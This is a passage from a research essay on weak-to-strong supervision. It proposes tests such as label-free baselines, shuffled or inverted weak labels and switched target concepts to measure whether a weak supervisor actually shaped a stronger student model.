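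One experiment in the follow-up resembles weak-to-strong supervision at full scale, except that benchmark scores were used to determine which methods worked. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours looking for training methods to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best method closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. Working towards a reliable score is much easier for a weak model than supervising a stronger one with only its own judgements as a guide.

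## Tests that show whether the supervisor mattered

To find out how much the weak supervisor contributed to a score, experimenters have to retrain the student with the weak labels removed, altered or switched to a different concept. A rule about which methods to allow can't show this. Published studies contain versions of most of these tests, but two are proposals: inverting the labels on a single topic, and switching the target through the weak labels instead of the prompt. Combining the tests into one protocol is also a proposal.

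### The label-free baseline

Take a supervisor that scores 60%, a method that uses its labels and scores 80%, and a ceiling of 85%. PGR is 20/25, or 0.80. If the same student reaches 78% on the same data without the supervisor, 18 of the 20 points were available without any weak labels. That is 0.72 of the 0.80. Seven points remain between the label-free baseline and the ceiling, and the weak labels close two of them:

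(student − label-free baseline) / (ceiling − label-free baseline) = 2/7 = 0.29

Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a measure like this, with the untrained student as the baseline. This adjusted PGR is much noisier than the ordinary one. On a test of 1,000 questions, if exactly one of the two students is right on 10% of them, the 95% interval for the two-point difference runs from about 0 to 4 points, so the adjusted PGR could be anywhere from 0 to 0.57.

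*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) argues that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the same strong model without weak supervision, and it criticises the original study for omitting that comparison. The criticism is fair for the headline results but slightly too broad, because Burns and colleagues did compare their chess students with models that had not been trained on weak labels, in an appendix. Those models had seen many chess games in pretraining, so they could already solve some puzzles from a bare list of moves. Training on labels from much weaker supervisors made some students worse than the pretrained model of the same size, although a PGR near zero suggests that such labels had little effect.

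On language tasks in the 2023 paper, a five-example prompt came close to fine-tuning for the largest models, which led to an early objection that prompting could explain much of the PGR. But those five examples had correct labels, so that prompt is not a label-free baseline. When Burns and colleagues used weak labels in the prompt instead, accuracy fell, and better supervisors gave higher accuracy. For the largest students, prompting with weak labels matched or beat plain fine-tuning on them, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both. So the objection is right that the knowledge was easy to elicit, but the results don't show that the supervisor was irrelevant.

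They also conjecture that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning. If so, a prompted baseline would score lower on a task that people can't do, and the supervisor would have more to contribute. This is a reason to repeat the comparison on less familiar tasks in addition to familiar ones.

Papers still vary in which comparisons they report. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares its method with other students trained on weak labels, and reports the performance of the supervisor and the ceiling. Wen and colleagues set a better standard in the automated-researcher study by including an unsupervised method and a zero-shot prompt that Anthropic had optimised for its own pretrained models.

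### Choosing a baseline that isn't too easy to beat

A zero-shot score alone can make the supervisor look more useful than it is. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* reports that Llama 2 70B did notably badly on two sets of maths problems when prompted without examples, and takes this as a sign that the model's abilities were not fully realised before training on weak labels. That is plausible, but the model might also have improved without a supervisor.

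Zero-shot accuracy is a poor guide to what training can achieve. Mao and colleagues found two checkpoints of one model that both scored 3.5% on new arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. Their comparison used ground truth, so it doesn't give a label-free baseline.

A good set of baselines would include the simple methods that did well in earlier studies, such as prompts with random labels and bootstrapping. Another is the method in *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), which starts from random or invalid labels and improves them over several rounds without a weak model. It did better than zero-shot prompting and about as well as prompting with correctly labelled examples, including on larger models.

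The most informative baseline is usually the method under test with its weak labels removed and everything else unchanged, including the amount of tuning. For a method that combines weak labels with a confidence loss, the baseline is the confidence loss alone. If the label-free version needs a substitute for the labels, such as a choice of which end of a probe means "true", the experimenters should supply only that and report it.

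A student can depend on its supervisor even when a label-free baseline scores just as high. For example, plain fine-tuning on weak labels and a separate label-free method could both reach 78%. The supervisor would be unnecessary for reaching that score, but the fine-tuned student would still depend on it and would have learned something else from different labels. To measure that dependence, experimenters have to change the labels.

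### Shuffling and inverting the weak labels

Shuffling gives each question a weak label that belonged to another question. The proportions of "yes" and "no" stay the same, but the labels no longer contain information about individual answers. Inverting changes every "yes" to "no" and vice versa. In both cases, the experimenters rerun the whole method on the changed labels and grade the student against the unchanged ground truth.

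The table shows what would happen to three idealised students on a balanced yes/no task. Each scores 80% with the original weak labels.

| Change to the weak labels | Student that ignores them | Student that takes only a sign from them | Student that follows them in detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Shuffled | 80% | 80% in some runs, 20% in others | About 50% |
| All inverted | 80% | 20% | 20% |
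| Inverted on chemistry questions only, a fifth of the data | 80% | 80% | 68% |

The middle column describes a method that finds two groups of answers by itself and uses the weak labels only to decide which group is "yes". It therefore takes only one yes-or-no decision from thousands of labels, even though inverting them reverses all its answers and makes it look completely dependent on the supervisor. Contrast-consistent search with an evolution strategy, the agents' method that scored 0.93, may work similarly.

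Two tests distinguish this student, which takes only a sign from the labels, from the one that follows them in detail. When the labels are shuffled, both students average about 50%, but the sign-only student's individual runs are either very good or very bad, so experimenters should shuffle several times and show every run. Inverting the labels on a single topic, such as chemistry, separates the students more directly. Most labels are unchanged, so the sign-only student still gets the sign right and stays at 80%. The other student drops to 20% on chemistry and stays at 80% elsewhere, for an average of 68%.

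Real students should fall between these columns, including one trained with an agreement filter. In the earlier example with independent errors, 93% of the labels the filter kept were right. Inverting every weak label would lower that to 71% and reduce the share of questions kept from 64% to 36%. The student would probably get worse but wouldn't reverse its answers, because every label in the training set would still match the answer it would have given itself.

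Inversion can also fail to detect a supervisor's influence. The agents' EM posterior method estimates how reliable the supervisor is, and a supervisor that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time. In the earlier example, a label of B from a 90%-reliable supervisor lowered A's probability from 0.8 to 0.31. Inversion changes that label to A. If the method then estimates that the supervisor is right only 10% of the time, A's probability is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), which is again 0.31. In principle the method could undo the inversion completely and score the same as before, even though the labels mattered. Shuffling the labels would reveal their influence, because it removes the information they carry.

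### What earlier label-changing experiments show

Researchers have for years used changed labels to study what models learn from examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) put 16 examples of each class in a prompt, inverted a growing share of their labels, and scored the model's answers against the true labels. If a model scores 80% with correct labels and follows its examples perfectly, it should score 20% when all the labels are inverted.

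The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, about 84% of the way to a complete reversal. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the versions with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, never fell clearly below chance.

A student that doesn't reverse its answers may therefore be relying on the usual meaning of words like "positive" and "negative". Wei and colleagues reduced this problem in a separate experiment by calling the classes "Foo" and "Bar". Weak-to-strong experimenters could do the same. These results come from prompts, but fine-tuning on thousands of labels would probably override a word's meaning more easily.

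A score near 50% after inversion is hard to interpret. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models that saw examples with inverted labels gave the inverted label on 51.6% of film reviews in one dataset and 52.6% in another. The paper concludes that the models became incoherent and did not learn the new rule. As support, it reports that the "override rate", the share of predictions that match both the true label and the inverted one, was zero. But no prediction can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model. The near-even split is better evidence, though it could come from a model that guesses on every question or from one that follows its examples on half of them. Only the individual answers would show which.

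Shuffling labels has a precedent in research on probes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gave each word a fixed random label and measured how well a probe could learn it. Because these labels have nothing to do with language, the probe has to learn them by itself. The paper defines "selectivity" as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. The same subtraction works for a weak-to-strong student. If a student scored 80% with real weak labels and 76% with shuffled ones, four points would depend on which question got which label.

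It also matters which examples swap labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on a model's state partway through its reasoning to predict which questions it would get right. A probe could do well just by learning which positions have higher success rates. One of the paper's controls shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes still beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so they had learned more than the success rate at each position.

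This kind of shuffle could expose the authorship shortcut in the coding task, where the weak labels only need to show which group of programs is better. Shuffling labels within each group would preserve the difference between the groups, which shuffling all the labels together would erase. If a student scored just as well after the within-group shuffle, the supervisor's judgements of individual programs would have added nothing.

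Labels can look almost unnecessary if the student has already seen the test questions. Wu and colleagues found that a Qwen model improved on MATH-500, a contaminated test, even when trained with random rewards. Changing the labels is therefore most informative when the test questions are new to the student and the students come from more than one model family, as Shao and colleagues recommend.

### Changing the quality of the supervisor

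A less drastic test is to replace the supervisor with a better or worse one, and many papers already contain the data for it. If the student's score stays flat while the supervisor's rises, the labels probably don't matter much. The table gives a rough estimate of this effect from the accuracies in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which uses two supervisors, GPT-2 and the more accurate Qwen-1.8B. It divides the student's gain in accuracy with the better supervisor by the difference in accuracy between the two supervisors.

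| Task | Difference between supervisors | Plain fine-tuning | Auxiliary confidence loss | Selective method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ | 19.1 points | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| BoolQ | 14.0 points | 1.07 | 1.45 | 1.06 |
| CosmosQA | 11.9 points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

A method unaffected by its supervisor would score 0 throughout. All three methods clearly depended on the weak labels, even on SciQ, where the student needed them least. But two supervisors are too few to show whether the student improves steadily as the labels get better or jumps once they are good enough to identify the right concept. Four or five would be enough to show this.

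Qwen-1.8B and GPT-2 differ in accuracy, but they may also make different kinds of mistakes, because Qwen-1.8B belongs to the same model family as the student. In theory, the kind of mistake can matter a great deal. Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the larger errors.

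Burns and colleagues varied which labels were wrong while keeping accuracy fixed. They started from ground truth and flipped as many labels as a weak model would get wrong. Depending on the version, the flipped labels were on random questions, the longest, the shortest, those on which the strong ceiling was least sure, or those it got right with most confidence. PGR varied widely between versions. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, the student picked up the errors much faster than it did with a real weak supervisor. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training.

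This is a sensitive test of whether a method depends on the weak labels, because the location of the errors would hardly affect a method that ignored the labels or used them only to choose a sign. The experimenters need ground truth to place the errors, which is legitimate because they are testing the method rather than training a student for use.

### Switching the target

A student can pass all these tests on a task where the supervisor and the student's own default agree about what is wanted. To test the steering claim, experimenters need one set of inputs that people could reasonably label in two ways. The LIAR statements would suit this, because Canavan and colleagues describe their labels for factual correctness and political leaning as uncorrelated. Canavan and colleagues switched the target by changing the prompt. The proposal here is to keep the prompt fixed and change the weak labels:

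1. Train one weak supervisor on each concept, with similar accuracy if possible.
2. Have each supervisor label the same statements, using neutral names such as "Foo" and "Bar".
3. Train a copy of the student on each set of weak labels with identical settings and a prompt that names neither concept.
4. Grade both students on both concepts, and train a ceiling model for each.

The table gives invented results for two methods, only one of which the supervisor can steer. Political leaning is the student's default.

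| Concept in the weak labels | Steerable method: facts | Steerable method: politics | Other method: facts | Other method: politics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual correctness | 72% | 53% | 52% | 82% |
| Political leaning | 51% | 84% | 51% | 84% |

The bottom row is the same for both methods, so an experiment that tested only the default concept would miss the difference between them. The ceilings also affect how to interpret low scores. If a student trained on ground truth reaches only 60% on factual correctness, the score of 52% may reflect missing knowledge more than a failure of steering.

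Unlike a benchmark with one target, this design limits the average accuracy that a label-free method can reach. The two students receive the same inputs and the same prompt, so a label-free method has no information about which concept is wanted and will give the same answers in both runs, apart from chance. If the two concepts are balanced and uncorrelated, they agree on half the statements and disagree on the other half. A fixed set of answers can match both concepts where they agree, but only one of them on each statement where they disagree. Its average accuracy across the two concepts can therefore be at most 75%. The steerable method averages 78% on the concepts its supervisors labelled, which no label-free method could match.

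People can also legitimately steer a model with prompts, so the experiment is worth repeating with a prompt that names the concept. If the student follows the prompt and ignores the labels, people can steer it only towards concepts they can describe.

Passing this test shows that weak labels can select factual correctness over politics, but not that they can select the truth over the supervisor's beliefs, because the labels fit those beliefs better than they fit the truth. Christiano and colleagues' human simulator could pass by imitating whichever supervisor it was given, so the student also has to outperform its supervisor.

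### New datasets and a list of every signal

A method can pass all these tests on one dataset because its developers tuned it there. To guard against this, researchers can choose new datasets and new pairs of models before seeing any results on them. Burns and colleagues set a precedent by holding out tasks, as did Wen and colleagues by transferring two agent-developed methods to maths and code, although they allowed new settings for the transfer. A stricter test would also fix the settings, or choose them using only weak labels. The label-free baseline has to be tested on the new tasks under the same rules.

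The experimenters should also record every signal that influenced the student. Research on weakly supervised learning, an older field that trains models on cheap and unreliable labels, shows why. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) found that methods which appeared to need only weak labels also used many correctly labelled validation examples, for early stopping among other things. Without those examples, the methods did no better than the weak labels. Training directly on the correct examples almost always beat the more sophisticated methods, and on most datasets about ten examples per class could be enough.

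*Stronger Than You Think* (2025) counts weak supervision as useful only if it leads to a significantly better model than training on the correct validation labels alone. The same rule would be fair for weak-to-strong methods. If a method uses 200 correct labels to choose a checkpoint or train a filter, the baseline should be able to train on those labels.

Canavan and colleagues show how to state such rules in advance. They allowed their methods to use a pretrained model, labelled examples of an easier task and unlabelled examples of the hard one. During training, the methods could not use information about which distracting features were present, how many labels were true or which questions had an objective answer. Only separate ceiling models received that information, so readers could see how much it helped.

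For a weak-to-strong paper, the list should cover at least:

- every use of ground truth, including the choice of checkpoint, settings and prompt, and the number of times anyone saw a test score
- facts about the dataset, such as its balance or the number of right answers per question
- labels from other tasks and output from other models
- rules that people wrote, such as which answers contradict each other

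More broadly, Burns and colleagues recommend that researchers studying superhuman models list the assumptions behind a result and test how much it changes when those assumptions fail. A list of signals is a good place to start because each one suggests an experiment without it.

### Which tests each claim needs

The table shows which of these tests each of the three claims needs. All three claims also need new datasets and a list of signals. Ground truth is always acceptable for training the weak supervisor, setting the ceiling and grading the result.

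| Claim | Tests | Signals the method may use | Result that counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervision | Label-free baseline, shuffled and inverted labels, one inverted topic, better and worse supervisors | Weak labels, and any other permitted signal that the baseline also gets | The score barely changes when the labels do, or the baseline does as well |
| Elicitation | Zero-shot and random-label prompts, comparison with the ceiling, questions newer than the model, several model families | Any label-free signal, with or without weak labels; correct labels from easier tasks if the paper reports them | The gain comes from the answer key, memorised questions or the way someone built the dataset |
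| Steering | Switched target, including a concept that isn't the default | Weak labels and label-free signals, with the same prompt and settings for both targets | The student gives the same answers whichever concept the supervisor labels |

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A student might learn a lot from its supervisor about a concept it already favours, yet be impossible to move to a different concept. A student that uses the labels only to choose a sign still depends on the supervisor, but a paper should say that the supervisor contributed one decision rather than supervision on thousands of answers.

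When there are several supervisors, success can mean that the student beats the combined labels it trained on, beats the best single supervisor, or matches a student trained on ground truth. Li and Cai prove that these do not imply one another, so a paper should state which one it uses.

### Objections to the tests

A label-free method that works is good news, even if these tests show that its supervisor didn't matter. Burns and colleagues write that getting strong alignment without any humans involved would make the problem much simpler and cheaper. The method keeps its score, but the result is evidence about elicitation, where it may be excellent, rather than about supervision. The distinction matters when the model's default is wrong, because people can correct it through their labels only if the method responds to its supervisor.

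Depending on a poor supervisor does not make a method good. A perfect imitator of a 60%-accurate supervisor would respond to every change in the labels, falling to 40% accuracy when they were inverted, but its PGR would be 0. Maximizing a method's sensitivity to the labels is therefore a poor goal. A good student would follow the supervisor's concept and correct its mistakes, so evidence of dependence counts only if the student also scores above both the supervisor and the label-free baseline.

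These two aims conflict to some extent. If a supervisor's labels are reversed on every chemistry question, the supervisor may misunderstand chemistry or may be deliberately applying a different standard to those questions. The labels are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the student should follow or correct them. If people can steer a student towards an unusual concept, their consistent mistakes can also mislead it. I don't think any training method can avoid this without other information, such as written instructions or a few carefully checked labels.

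The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows how well the best possible label-free baseline could do. The 78% in the worked example is only the best result so far, and someone might later reach 80% without the supervisor. The weak labels could then no longer be credited with the two-point gain, even though the original experiment had not changed.

Mao and colleagues offer a partial solution in their definition of reachability. They fix a family of training procedures and a budget in advance, including the rules for inputs, supervision, selection and stopping. Reachability is the highest average performance that any procedure in the family attains from a given starting model:

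Reach(model, budget) = the maximum, over the permitted procedures, of average performance across runs

When the comparison is with a family of label-free procedures, claiming that the supervisor mattered means that no procedure in the family did as well on average within the given budget. The comparison uses averages because the best of many lucky runs would set the baseline too high. The claim is still provisional, and a narrow family would make the test easy to pass. Experimenters can guard against that by including the strongest published label-free methods and tuning them as thoroughly as their own.

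Picking the best of several baselines by test score also uses ground truth, and it makes the baseline look slightly better than it is. This makes the supervisor's contribution look smaller, so it is tolerable in a paper that claims the supervisor mattered. It would be too generous to a paper that claims its label-free method makes supervisors unnecessary.
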